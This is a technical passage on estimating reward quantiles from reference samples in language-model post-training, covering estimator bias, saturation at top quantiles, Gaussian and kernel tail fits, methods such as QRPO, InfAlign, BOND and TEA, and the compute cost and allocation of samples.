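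The bias is zero at both ends of the scale and, in relative terms, largest at the median, where ten samples inflate the average reward by a factor of 3.3. If it multiplied every reward by the same factor, it would only act like a different $\beta$. Because it varies, the policy trains, on average, on a flatter transform than the intended one. A response at the very top should earn 2.7 times as much as one at $q=0.9$, but it earns 2.6 times as much with 100 samples and only 1.9 times as much with ten.

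The following table shows the average error in the estimate of $e^{10q}$ at $q=0.9$.

| Estimate | $n=10$ | $n=20$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: $e^{10\hat q}$ | +41% | +22% | +4.5% |
| Add-one smoothing | −34% | −18% | −3.6% |
| Plain, divided by $e^{50\hat q(1-\hat q)/n}$ | +23% | +6.5% | +0.3% |
| Sum of unbiased powers | −29% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Add-one smoothing merely exchanges an overestimate for an underestimate of similar size. The third row corrects the plain estimate with the second-order formula, using $\hat q$ in place of the unknown $q$. The last row uses the power series of the exponential,

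$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{10^k}{k!}\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This works well from about 20 samples, but with ten, the missing terms still account for 29 percent of the total. The count can take only $n+1$ values, so one can compute the sum for each value before training and store the results in a table.

Balashankar and colleagues use the plain estimate, and their error bound covers the calibrated reward only before the transform. With 100 samples, the bound of 0.136 becomes a factor of up to $e^{1.36}$, or 3.9, in the transformed reward. For one response at $q=0.9$, the bias of 4.5 percent is small compared with the noise of about 30 percent. Averaging over about 45 similar prompts reduces the noise to the level of the bias, and with more prompts the bias is larger than the noise. A bias of 4.5 percent hardly changes the shape of the transform, so correcting it is optional with 100 samples,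 but with 20 or fewer the correction is worth the few lines of code it takes.

### Choosing responses by their estimated quantile

Suppose we draw $n$ reference samples for a prompt and keep the best one as a training response. Its leave-one-out estimate is 1 for every prompt, because it beat all the other samples, but its true quantile averages only $n/(n+1)$. Leave-one-out removes the bias for a sample picked at random, but not for one picked by its rank.

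In one version of off-policy training, Matrenok and colleagues kept the best and worst of six generated responses. The true quantile averages $6/7=0.86$ for the best response and $1/7=0.14$ for the worst, but ranking each against the other five would give 1 and 0. At $\beta=0.003$, where the threshold is 0.983, training would then raise the probability of every best response, although only about 10 percent of them have a true quantile above the threshold. Ranking the kept responses against separately drawn reference samples gives the correct averages, even with one reference sample per prompt ($n=1$), because the selection used only the six responses' rewards and the reference samples are drawn independently of those.

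Filtering a dataset across prompts causes a similar bias, even with separate reference samples. ReST, an earlier method that Matrenok and colleagues discuss, includes a variant that fine-tunes a model only on responses above a reward-quantile threshold. Suppose we generate one response per prompt from the reference policy, rank each against its own ten reference samples, and keep those that beat all ten. Some of the kept responses are excellent, but others were kept because their reference samples happened to be weak. All the kept responses have an estimated quantile of 1, but their true quantiles average $11/12$, or about 0.92.

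More generally, among reference-policy responses that score at or above $c$ of $n$ independent samples, the average true quantile is

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

Add-one smoothing gives the correct mean quantile for reference-policy responses that share the same count. This follows from Bayes' rule, since the quantiles of these responses are uniform before we see the count. The formula is a poor way to estimate a logarithm, however. For responses from a stronger model, its estimates are too low near the top, because more of those responses have high quantiles.

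Choosing the response with the highest estimated quantile for a prompt doesn't bias that response's estimate if all the candidates are compared against the same separately drawn samples. Sampling error can't reverse the candidates' order, so if ties are broken by raw reward, the choice doesn't depend on which samples were drawn. If each candidate had its own samples, one could win because its samples happened to have low rewards, and its estimate would be biased upward.

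When a filter has to work across prompts, the remedy is to draw a second set of reference samples for the responses that pass and compute their training labels from that set alone. If the filter keeps 10 percent of the prompts, this requires 10 percent more sampling. Model selection also requires separate data. Matrenok and colleagues chose checkpoints on one half of their held-out prompts and reported results on the other.

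### Errors shared by all responses to a prompt

An unusually weak set of reference samples makes every response to the prompt look better than it is. Take two responses with quantiles $q_a\le q_b$. Any sample at or below the first is also at or below the second, so the two counts tend to err in the same direction:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat q_a,\hat q_b)=\frac{q_a(1-q_b)}{n}$$

For quantiles of 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation between the errors is 0.51. For 0.85 and 0.9, it is 0.79. Neither depends on $n$.

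For a fixed list, the shared error behaves like a bias, because more responses to the same prompt cannot average it out. If we rank $m$ reference-policy responses against one list of $n$ samples, the error in their average quantile has variance

$$\frac{1}{12n}\left(1+\frac1m\right)$$

When a prompt's responses share one list of reference samples, going from one response to infinitely many only halves the variance of the error in their average label. With ten reference samples, the standard deviation falls from 0.13 toward a limit of 0.09. In the LeetCode experiment, each problem had 20 training responses. If these were separate from the 20 reference samples and the rewards were continuous, the error in a problem's average label would have a standard deviation of 0.066. With a separate list of reference samples for every response, it would be 0.020.

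The effect of an error shared by all responses to a prompt depends on the training method. QRPO compares every quantile with the same threshold, so a shared error of 0.09 shifts all the prompt's target log ratios by 0.9 at $\beta=0.1$. PPO with the identity transform can learn the offset as part of the prompt's expected reward and subtract it. With the exponential transform, the offset multiplies the rewards instead. With 100 samples, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.029, so a typical list changes all the transformed rewards for its prompt by a factor of about 1.3, which acts like a change in $\beta$ for that prompt.

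More epochs with the same stored rewards do not help, and PPO can make the problem worse by returning to a prompt many times and learning the accidental gaps between its stored rewards. Splitting 20 stored samples across four epochs does not help either, because using five per epoch gives the same average quantile as using all 20 each time, and the bias of a logarithm or exponential of the quantile is larger with five. Only new reference samples reduce the error that the epochs share for a given prompt, although this error does average out across similar prompts.

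Shared errors also affect evaluation. For example, an evaluation might report the average quantile over 500 prompts, with eight responses and one list of ten reference samples per prompt. Treating the 4,000 estimates as independent gives a standard error of 0.0020 from the reference samples, but the correct figure is 0.0043 for responses near the reference policy's level. Computing the standard error from the 500 per-prompt averages accounts for the correlation. When comparing two trained models, it is best to rank both against the same lists, because much of the shared error then cancels in the difference.

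## Responses better than almost every reference sample

Small values of $\beta$ and best-of-N objectives put most of their weight on the highest quantiles, where counting reference samples gives the least information.

When the reward is the quantile, the quantiles of the optimal policy's responses have a density proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, so for small $\beta$ the distance from the top, $1-q$, is approximately exponential with mean $\beta$. Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. The best of $N$ reference responses has a quantile at or below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so its distance from the top averages $1/(N+1)$.

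| Objective | Median true quantile of the resulting responses |
|---|---|
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.931 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 0.9931 |
| $\beta=0.001$ | 0.9993 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.841 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.958 |
| Best-of-128 | 0.9946 |

A quantile estimated by counting $n$ samples is a multiple of $1/n$. With 20 samples, the two highest possible estimates are 0.95 and 1, and four of these six medians lie between them.

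The standard error of $\hat q$ does shrink near the top, but $1-q$ shrinks faster. Relative to $1-q$, the error is

$$\frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat q)}{1-q}=\sqrt{\frac{q}{n(1-q)}}$$

At $q=0.99$ with 100 samples, this is about 100 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent takes 9,900 samples.

### Saturation

A response is saturated when it beats every stored reference sample, so that its empirical quantile is 1 however good it is. A response with true quantile $q$ beats all $n$ samples with probability $q^n$. For $q=0.99$, this probability is 90 percent with ten samples, 82 percent with 20 and still 37 percent with 100. Saturation becomes more common during training, as the policy's responses improve.

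The estimated quantile saturates at the reward of the best reference sample. With $n$ samples, the true quantile of the best one averages $n/(n+1)$ but varies by chance. With 100 samples, it lies between 0.970 and 0.9995 for 90 percent of prompts. With ten, that range is 0.74 to 0.995.

Saturated quantile estimates do not distinguish among the best responses. With $\beta=0.001$, the optimal policy would cut the probability of a response with a true quantile of 0.99 to about 1/22 of its original value, and multiply the probability of one with a true quantile of 0.9999 by about 900. If both are saturated, QRPO's target multiplies each probability by 1,000. The raw rewards still show which response is better, but not how far apart the two are on the quantile scale.

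The size of the error depends on how $1/n$ compares with $\beta$ or $1/N$. At $\beta=0.1$, treating a response with $q=0.95$ as if it had $q=1$ inflates its target probability by a factor of only 1.6. For a response with $q=0.99$, saturation raises the best-of-$N$ weight $q^{N-1}$ to 1 from 0.93 when $N=8$ and from 0.28 when $N=128$.

A ceiling also helps, because a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model can't score higher than any other saturated response. Sessa and colleagues make a related argument for the logarithm of the quantile, which penalizes bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones. They conjecture that this makes training more robust to such exploitation, but they did not test this separately.

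### Fitting a curve to the rewards

A count uses only whether each reference reward is above or below the response's reward. The alternatives also use the distances between rewards, so they can give saturated responses different quantiles, but they are more sensitive to rescaling of the rewards.

The simplest alternative assumes that the rewards for a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. One computes their mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and estimates

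$$\hat q=\Phi\left(\frac{R(x,y)-m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The ten rewards from the first example have $m=1.32$ and $s=1.77$. A response with a reward of 5.0 is 2.08 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a quantile of 0.981. A reward of 7.0 is 3.21 standard deviations above it and gives 0.9993. Both responses are saturated under the count.

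Now suppose the true distribution has the same mean and standard deviation but the heavier tail of Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The last column of the table gives the true quantiles in that case. The fourth column is for the smoothed density described below.

| Reward | Count | Gaussian fit | Smoothed density | Truth with the heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (response A) | 0.7 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.723 |
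| 3.9 (response B) | 0.9 | 0.927 | 0.885 | 0.957 |
| 5.0 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| 7.0 | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

At a reward of 5.0, the Gaussian fit is almost exactly right. At 7.0, it implies that one reference response in 1,490 would score higher, but the true figure is one in 174. With $\beta=0.001$, the target probability of a response with reward 7.0 would be about 510 times its original probability instead of three times. Ten samples can't reveal the problem, because the fit and the true distribution differ most where there are no samples.

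The count does even worse on this list, where it is off by a factor of 1,000. But the count is unbiased, while the Gaussian fit stays too high no matter how many prompts the training set contains. With plentiful data, QRPO can therefore do better with a noisy count than with a smooth but biased curve.

If the rewards are normal and $n$ is large, a count needs about 1.6 times as many samples as the fit to reach the same precision at the median, 3.8 times as many at $q=0.99$ and 15 times as many at $q=0.999$. With few samples, errors in $m$ and $s$ make the fit overconfident for high rewards. The standard correction divides by $s\sqrt{1+1/n}$ instead of $s$ and replaces $\Phi$ with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For the reward of 7.0, this lowers the estimate from 0.9993 to 0.993.

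A light or bounded upper tail causes the opposite error. If test pass rates for a problem have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a program that passes every test gets a Gaussian quantile of 0.84, although no program can score higher. Matrenok and colleagues considered deriving the partition function from an assumed reward distribution but decided against it because a wrong assumption could cause significant errors.

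### Smoothing the counts

A kernel density estimate avoids choosing one shape for the whole distribution. It replaces each reference reward $R_i$ with a narrow normal curve centred on it. The resulting quantile is a count with soft edges:

$$\hat q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\left(\frac{R(x,y)-R_i}{h}\right)$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the curves. Scott's rule, a common automatic choice, is $h=s\,n^{-1/5}$, which gives 1.12 for the ten rewards. A smaller bandwidth brings the estimate closer to the plain count.

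The method can follow skewed distributions and distributions with several peaks, but its estimates above the highest sample are based on little data. At a reward of 7.0, the single sample at 4.7 contributes 99 percent of the estimated probability of a higher reward. At higher rewards, the estimate approaches 1 at a rate that depends on the bandwidth and hardly at all on the data. Smoothing also widens the distribution, so response B's estimate falls below its count.

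In *ABoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) used this estimator to decide which prompts should get more best-of-N samples. They plotted the rewards for individual AlpacaEval prompts, pairing each of four language models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) with each of three reward models (RM-Mistral, FsfairX and ArmoRM). They describe the distributions for all twelve pairs as smooth, with few peaks and sometimes skewed, and call them easy to learn.

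The support for "easy to learn" is indirect. Raman and colleagues judged the shapes from histograms, without a formal test of fit. Their method estimated each distribution from 90 samples and usually did better than giving every prompt the same number of samples, with median win rates between 0.54 and 0.62. But good allocation requires only a rough idea of how much each prompt would gain from a few dozen more samples, not accurate probabilities at the 99th percentile. Raman and colleagues also warn that the estimator may fail for reward models with discrete scores.

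The skew depended on both the language model and the reward model. With Qwen's responses, ArmoRM's rewards were strongly left-skewed for the vast majority of prompts, while the other two reward models showed much less left skew. With the other three language models, the skew of ArmoRM's rewards was similar to that of the other reward models. Matrenok and colleagues, who also used ArmoRM for chat, report right tails in their reward distributions. A curve that suits one pair of models may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same reward model.

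### Extrapolating from the upper tail

If a curve has to describe only the top of the distribution, a poor fit in the middle doesn't matter. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) assumes that rewards above some threshold follow a Gaussian curve and leaves the rest of the distribution unrestricted. It aims to predict the average reward of the best of $N$ responses from far fewer than $N$ samples. The method has four steps.

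1. Choose a tail fraction $\alpha$, for which they used 0.2, and keep the top $\alpha/2$ of the sampled rewards.
2. Compute the mean $\hat\mu_{\text{tail}}$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{tail}}$ of the rewards kept.
3. Work back to the Gaussian curve that would have such a tail. With $z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$, let $\lambda$ be the mean of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds $z$, and $\delta=1+z\lambda-\lambda^2$ its variance. Then $\hat\sigma=\hat\sigma_{\text{tail}}/\sqrt{\delta}$ and $\hat\mu=\hat\mu_{\text{tail}}-\hat\sigma\lambda$.
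4. Predict $\hat\mu+\hat\sigma E(N)$, where $E(N)$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws.

They prove that with $m$ samples the prediction error is at most of order $\sqrt{\log N/m}$, plus a term that vanishes quickly as $N$ grows. So the target $N$ can be much larger than $m$, provided the tail is Gaussian.

The same fit gives quantiles. Let $a$ be the share of reference samples above a threshold $r$. One can count as usual up to $r$ and use

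$$\hat q=1-a\cdot\frac{1-\Phi\big((R-\hat\mu)/\hat\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((r-\hat\mu)/\hat\sigma\big)}$$

for a higher reward $R$. The two parts meet at $1-a$, so the estimate never reverses the order of two responses.

Errors in the fit affect estimates of top quantiles much more than estimates of the average maximum. With 100 reference samples, the top tenth contains only ten rewards, so $\hat\sigma$ has a standard error of about a third of its value. For a response with a true quantile of 0.999, an error of that size gives an estimate of about 0.997 or 0.9999, depending on its direction.

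Li and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with 5,000 rewards for each of two partial answers to a competition maths problem. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers, and a Skywork reward model scored them. Li and colleagues measured fit with $R^2$, which is 1 when the sorted rewards match the fitted curve's quantiles perfectly. Fitting only the top 20 percent of rewards raised $R^2$ from 0.985 to 0.996 for one answer and from 0.971 to 0.999 for the other. They plotted nine more distributions from the same two models.

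A test on maths problems used the predictions to choose which partial answer to continue. With a budget of 500 samples, the total reward was 91.2, compared with 61.5 when choosing by average reward. The tail fit evidently helps to rank candidates, which is easier than estimating the probability of a very high reward.

### Training for best-of-N with few rollouts

In May 2026 the same team turned the prediction into a training method. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) considers a model that will answer with the best of $N$ responses but can be trained on only $m$ rollouts (sampled responses) per prompt, with $m$ much smaller than $N$. The problem is still to estimate an upper tail from too few samples, but the rollouts come from the policy in training, so the method doesn't measure quantiles against a fixed reference policy.

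Their method, Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), aims to increase

$$\mu_\alpha+\tilde c_N\,\sigma_\alpha$$

where $\mu_\alpha$ and $\sigma_\alpha$ are the mean and standard deviation of the top share $\alpha$ of a prompt's rewards. They set $\alpha=0.25$. If the upper half of the distribution is Gaussian, this sum is almost exactly the average best-of-N reward. The constant $\tilde c_N$ is about 2.7 for $N=128$ and 3.6 for $N=512$, so a larger $N$ gives more weight to the spread of the tail.

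For each prompt, TEA samples $m$ rollouts and estimates the tail's threshold $r$, mean and standard deviation from the best quarter. A rollout in that quarter with reward $u$ then gets a weight proportional to

$$(u-r)+\frac{\tilde c_N}{2\sigma_\alpha}\Big((u-\mu_\alpha)^2-(r-\mu_\alpha)^2\Big)$$

and the others get zero. In practice, TEA also replaces negative weights with zero and subtracts the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its final weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. The squared term gives extra weight to rewards far above the threshold.

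The estimated gradient has a bias of order $1/m$. A variant called Prefix-TEA reduces the bias to order $1/m^2$ by combining estimates from the first 40, 48, 56 and all 64 rollouts, with weights that make the $1/m$ terms cancel. This guarantee applies to the theoretical estimator, before the practical changes to the weights.

Li and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, with 64 rollouts per prompt, and evaluated it on 250 other prompts. The table shows the average reward of the best response. "Normalized GRPO" also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and "BoN-max second" trains only on the best rollout, weighted by the difference between its reward and the second-best rollout's.

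| Training method | Single response | Best-of-16 | Best-of-128 | Best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| Normalized GRPO | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| BoN-max second | −1.45 | 8.55 | 12.51 | 13.54 |
| Prefix-TEA | 0.40 | 9.69 | 13.59 | 14.55 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

TEA has the highest reward in every column, but tail extrapolation explains only part of its gain over GRPO. Normalization alone achieves 62 percent of that gain at best-of-128. The gain is slightly larger for a single response than for best-of-128, so training improved the whole distribution, not only its upper tail. Prefix-TEA did slightly worse than TEA, which suggests that the $1/m$ bias was not the main problem at this sample size.

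TEA still outperformed GRPO with fewer rollouts per prompt. It raised the best-of-512 reward over GRPO's by 1.52 with 64 rollouts, 1.43 with 32 and 0.87 with 16. The formula assumed $N=128$ in these runs. Setting $N$ to 512, the number of responses in the evaluation, cut the gain with 64 rollouts to 0.46. Li and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between bias and variance and treat $N$ as a setting to tune. This evidence suggests that 64 rollouts support only a moderate extrapolation.

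TEA also did better than GRPO with a larger Llama model, a Qwen model, another set of prompts and another reward model. The confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs. In each setting, the same reward model was used to train the policy and score the results. As a partial check, another language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, compared the selected answers. It picked TEA over GRPO on 60.8 percent of the prompts at best-of-128, and over normalized GRPO on 54.4 percent. With 250 prompts, the result against normalized GRPO could be chance.

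Li and colleagues also checked the tail assumption for each prompt by comparing the rewards between the 80th and 99th percentiles with a Gaussian curve. The median $R^2$ was 0.98, and at least 82 percent of prompts reached 0.95. This is weaker support than it seems, because an exponential tail, which falls off more slowly than a Gaussian one, would have an $R^2$ of about 0.99 over the same range if there were no sampling noise. Beyond that range the two differ greatly. A Gaussian curve fitted to the exponential tail would estimate a true quantile of 0.999 as 0.99985. Li and colleagues list other tail shapes as future work, along with pass/fail rewards, which can't have a smooth tail.

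### Predicting the quantile with a network

The learned quantile model from the BOND paper needs no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution. Sessa and colleagues initialized it from a copy of the reference policy and trained it alongside the main policy. They suggest it could also be trained in advance with a fixed number of samples, or reused.

Their experiment provides little evidence about the top of the scale. It used best-of-8, for which the difference between 0.99 and 1 hardly matters, and measured success with 32 reference samples, too few to distinguish most quantiles above 0.97. At $q=0.999$, a response loses only one comparison in a thousand, so the network needs thousands of comparisons on similar prompts and responses to learn to distinguish this quantile from 0.99. The training loss also doesn't force the network to give a higher quantile to a response with a higher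 reward.

Sessa and colleagues mention three improvements that they did not test: enforcing the correct order, assuming a form such as a Gaussian, and quantile regression. For the Gaussian form, a network could predict a mean and a standard deviation from the prompt. In quantile regression, it would predict the reward $r_\tau$ below which a share $\tau$ of the reference rewards falls, by minimizing the average of

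$$\tau\max(R-r_\tau,0)+(1-\tau)\max(r_\tau-R,0)$$

over reference rewards $R$. Predictions for several values of $\tau$ would give a scale for each prompt, on which one could look up any response's reward. For $\tau=0.99$, only one reference reward in 100 lies above the correct value, so this approach also needs many similar prompts to learn the tail.

### Checking the tail across prompts

A single prompt rarely has enough samples to test estimates of the highest quantiles, but the earlier check with fresh reference responses works for any of these estimators. With continuous rewards and one fresh response for each of 10,000 prompts, an accurate estimator should assign about 100 responses a quantile above 0.99 and about ten a quantile above 0.999.

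With the heavier tail from the worked example, a Gaussian fit with exactly the right mean and standard deviation would put 137 responses above 0.99 and 64 above 0.999. The check also detects lists that are too short. Even if the rewards are normal, Gaussian fits to ten samples put about 82 responses above 0.999, because $m$ and $s$ are estimated with error. Using the t distribution instead brings the expected number back to ten.

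## What the estimation costs

Nearly all the compute for estimating reward quantiles goes into the batch job before training, which generates $n$ responses per prompt and evaluates the reward of each. Looking up a quantile afterwards takes almost no compute.

### Generations and reward evaluations

The first three rows of the table use the prompt counts (before filtering) and sample sizes from the final QRPO runs by Matrenok and colleagues. The last row applies InfAlign's 100 samples to the largest of their datasets. The GPU-hours are based on an assumed 500 tokens per response and 5,000 generated tokens per second on one GPU. Both are round numbers for illustration, and real throughput can differ several-fold.

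| Dataset | Prompts | $n$ | Generations, and as many reward evaluations | GPU-hours for generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | 98,000 | 1 | 98,000 | 2.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 3 | 183,405 | 5.1 |
| LeetCode | 2,641 | 20 | 52,820 | 1.5 |
| Magpie-Air | 98,000 | 100 | 9,800,000 | 272 |

Even the estimation in the last row is feasible. It would take about a day and a half on eight GPUs, the number that Matrenok and colleagues used for training.

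Scoring a response with a reward model takes less time than generating it, because the model processes the finished response in a single pass. Code, however, is scored by running up to 100 tests per program, so the LeetCode row requires up to 5.3 million test executions, which run on CPUs and need a sandbox.

Storage is negligible. 9.8 million rewards take 39 megabytes at four bytes each. Keeping the responses as well takes about 20 gigabytes at 2,000 characters each.

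The stored rewards don't depend on $\beta$, the learning rate or the transform, so one batch of reference samples can serve multiple training runs. For each starting model and chat dataset, Matrenok and colleagues tried nine combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate on three kinds of training responses, and all 27 runs could share the same reference samples. Switching to a new starting model or doing more supervised fine-tuning on the same one requires a new batch, because either change replaces the reference policy.

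### Where InfAlign's 29 percent comes from

Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration took about 29 percent of their total training time. They drew 100 samples per prompt and trained for the equivalent of 80 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training prompts. A forward pass runs the text through the network once. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much computation, so training on a response costs three forward passes. Counting each reference sample as one forward pass gives

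$$\frac{100}{100+80\times 3}=\frac{100}{340}\approx 0.29$$

This count leaves out some of the work on both sides. Each reference sample needs a pass through the reward model as well as a generation. PPO also has to generate a response in every epoch, score it, and compute its reference probability for the KL penalty. Generation is also slow relative to the computation involved, because the model produces one token at a time, whereas a training pass processes all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

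Let $g$ be the time to generate a response, divided by the time for one forward pass over the same text. If all the networks are the same size and PPO samples one response per prompt in each epoch, calibration takes $100(g+1)$ units of time and PPO takes $80(g+5)$. Calibration then accounts for $200/680$ of the total time, or 29 percent, when $g=1$, and 48 percent when $g=10$. For very large $g$, its share approaches $100/180$, or 56 percent, because it then depends only on how many responses calibration and PPO each generate.

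Two further omissions make the estimated share too high. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and if this network is as large as the policy, the share falls to 22 percent for $g=1$ and 43 percent for $g=10$. Calibration also has all its prompts available from the start, so it can process very large batches, and its $g$ should be lower than PPO's. The 29 percent figure is therefore plausible for computation, but a poor guide to elapsed time on other hardware.

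It is also specific to a long training run. On the chat datasets, QRPO makes a single pass over the data and trains on two responses per prompt, which takes as much compute as six forward passes. By InfAlign's method of counting, reference sampling then accounts for 14 percent of the total compute on Magpie-Air, with one sample per prompt, and 33 percent on UltraFeedback, with three. On LeetCode, with 20 samples and 20 training responses per prompt, the share is 25 percent. With 100 samples per prompt on Magpie-Air, it would be 94 percent.

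### InfAlign-CTRL and GRPO with equal numbers of rollouts

GRPO needs no stored samples because it compares each response with others from the same group. Balashankar and colleagues tested whether calibrating in advance is a good use of samples by comparing InfAlign-CTRL with GRPO. They gave GRPO groups of 100 responses per prompt, matching InfAlign-CTRL's 100 reference samples, and trained it for only two epochs to keep the total number of rollouts similar. They don't state the totals, but 80 PPO epochs with one response per prompt would bring InfAlign-CTRL to 180 rollouts per prompt, including the reference samples, compared with 200 for GRPO.

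InfAlign-CTRL did better than GRPO when both models answered with the best of four responses, and their ordinary win rates were comparable. The best-of-4 result is less surprising, because InfAlign's transform targets best-of-$N$ and GRPO's objective does not. The comparable win rates are better evidence that ranking against stored samples wastes little of the budget.

With the same number of rollouts, GRPO and InfAlign-CTRL can require different amounts of computation. If GRPO trains on all 200 of its responses, its training takes 600 pass-equivalents, compared with 240 for InfAlign-CTRL.

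GRPO normally draws new groups from the improving policy, but Balashankar and colleagues fixed the policy that generated GRPO's rollouts. Both methods therefore measured rewards against responses from the starting model. The experiment compares two ways to use about 200 rollouts, and it can't show whether updating the reference along with the policy would work better. It also removes a likely advantage of GRPO, since fresh groups contain the kind of response the current policy writes.

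### Using each sample more than once

Reference samples can also serve as training responses, as long as each response is compared only with the others. In the LeetCode experiment, separate sets of 20 training responses and 20 reference samples per problem would require 105,640 generations. Using one set for both would halve that and still leave each response 19 others to compare with.

The off-policy chat experiments offered a similar way to reduce generation. The team generated six responses per prompt and trained on two of them. If the two are chosen at random, each can be ranked against the other five responses without generating more. With five comparisons, the standard error at the median is 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the single reference sample on Magpie-Air. The six responses must be generated with the reference policy's sampling settings, and the method doesn't work for the best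 and worst of the six, because the selection already determines their ranks.

Sampling several responses to one prompt also saves computation, because the model's intermediate results for the prompt's tokens are the same for every response. The software can compute them once and keep them in memory. With a prompt of $P$ tokens and $n$ responses of $L$ tokens each, this reduces the number of tokens to process from $n(P+L)$ to $P+nL$. For a 1,000-token document with 20 summaries of 250 tokens, the total falls from 25,000 to 6,000. For a 50-token question with 20 answers of 500 tokens, it falls only from 11,000 to 10,050. The time saved is proportionally smaller in both cases, because a model processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates response tokens. vLLM can share the prompt computation when a single request asks for all $n$ responses. A reward model that processes text from left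 to right can also reuse the prompt computation across responses.

### Giving some prompts more samples

Using the same $n$ for every prompt is simple, but the error of a quantile estimate depends on $q$, so an uneven allocation could reduce the total error. Raman and colleagues use a two-stage method to allocate responses unevenly in best-of-N sampling. In their main experiments, each batch of five prompts shared a budget of 600 responses.

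1. Draw 90 responses for each prompt, score them and fit a kernel density estimate to the rewards.
2. Use simulated draws from the fitted curves to predict how much another response would raise each prompt's highest reward. Assign the remaining 150 responses one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest predicted gain, and then generate them all together.

Choosing greedily is optimal under the fitted curves, because each additional response raises the expected maximum by less than the one before. Raman and colleagues illustrate the gain with two prompts that have pass/fail rewards and pass probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. With 25 responses each, the expected number of prompts with a correct response is 1.72. Drawing ten for each and then giving the other 30 to a prompt that still has no correct response raises this to 1.87. On real chat prompts, the two-stage method was competitive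 with equal allocations with 20 percent larger budgets.

This rule would be a poor one for quantiles, because it favours prompts with a wide upper tail, which has no effect on the variance of a count, $q(1-q)/n$. To minimize the summed variance, we need the general formula in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026), a paper on rollouts for reinforcement learning. If an estimate for prompt $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, and the total budget is $B$ samples, the best allocation is

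$$n_i=B\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}$$

One more sample reduces the variance for prompt $i$ by about $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$. At the optimum this reduction must be equal for all prompts, since otherwise moving a sample from one prompt to another would lower the total variance. The total variance is then $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/B$, while an equal allocation over $M$ prompts gives $M\sum_i\sigma_i^2/B$.

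For quantiles, $\sigma_i=\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}$. If each prompt has one training response and the true quantiles are uniform, the average of $\sigma_i$ is $\pi/8=0.393$ and the average of $\sigma_i^2$ is $1/6$. The ratio of the two totals is $0.393^2/0.167=0.93$, so even an allocation based on the exact quantiles would reduce the variance by only 7 percent, which hardly justifies a second round of sampling.

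The reduction is larger with the exponential transform $e^{10u}$, about 70 percent by the same calculation, because errors at high quantiles count far more than other errors. But achieving it requires knowing in advance which responses will be ranked. In InfAlign-CTRL, PPO generates those responses later, many for each prompt. At the start of training, their quantiles are uniform for every prompt, so there is no reason to give one prompt more samples than another.

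If the first round of samples determines the size of the second, pooling the two rounds biases the estimate. Using only the second round for the label avoids this, as long as every prompt gets at least one new sample. Averaging the two rounds' estimates with weights fixed in advance is also unbiased and uses both rounds.

Pass/fail rewards are a better case for uneven allocation, because the pass probability $p$ differs between prompts and determines the quantiles. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study such rewards for training rollouts. Their method, VIP (Variance-Informed Predictive allocation), predicts each prompt's current pass probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates from past results on similar prompts. It then divides a fixed number of rollouts among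 the prompts in a batch so that the predicted gradient variance is as small as possible. For RLOO, with $n$ rollouts and rewards of 1 and −1, they derive a variance of

$$\frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the size of a single response's gradient. The derivation assumes that this size is uncorrelated with the reward and that training has no KL penalty. By this formula, a prompt with $p=0.5$ should get about 2.3 times as many rollouts beyond the first as one with $p=0.05$. Nguyen and colleagues report that VIP outperformed equal allocation and simpler rules on several benchmarks for mathematical reasoning and information retrieval.

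Two other papers favour prompts with varied rewards. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that a prompt's contribution to the GRPO gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, and concludes that the prompts with the most variance are the most informative. The bound shows that low-variance prompts contribute little, but it doesn't prove that high-variance prompts contribute much. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) divides a fixed number of rollouts among prompts, using reward variance as one of its criteria.

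VIP's rule also applies to mid-rank quantiles for pass/fail rewards, because the error for both passing and failing responses is half the error in the estimated pass rate, with variance $p(1-p)/(4n)$. It does not apply to QRPO's discrete formula, where the target log ratio of a passing response has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$ at small $\beta$. The best allocation for these targets gives a prompt with $p=0.05$ more than four times as many samples as one with $p=0.5$, whereas VIP gives more to the prompt with $p=0.5$. Uneven allocation should therefore be based on the error in the final training target.

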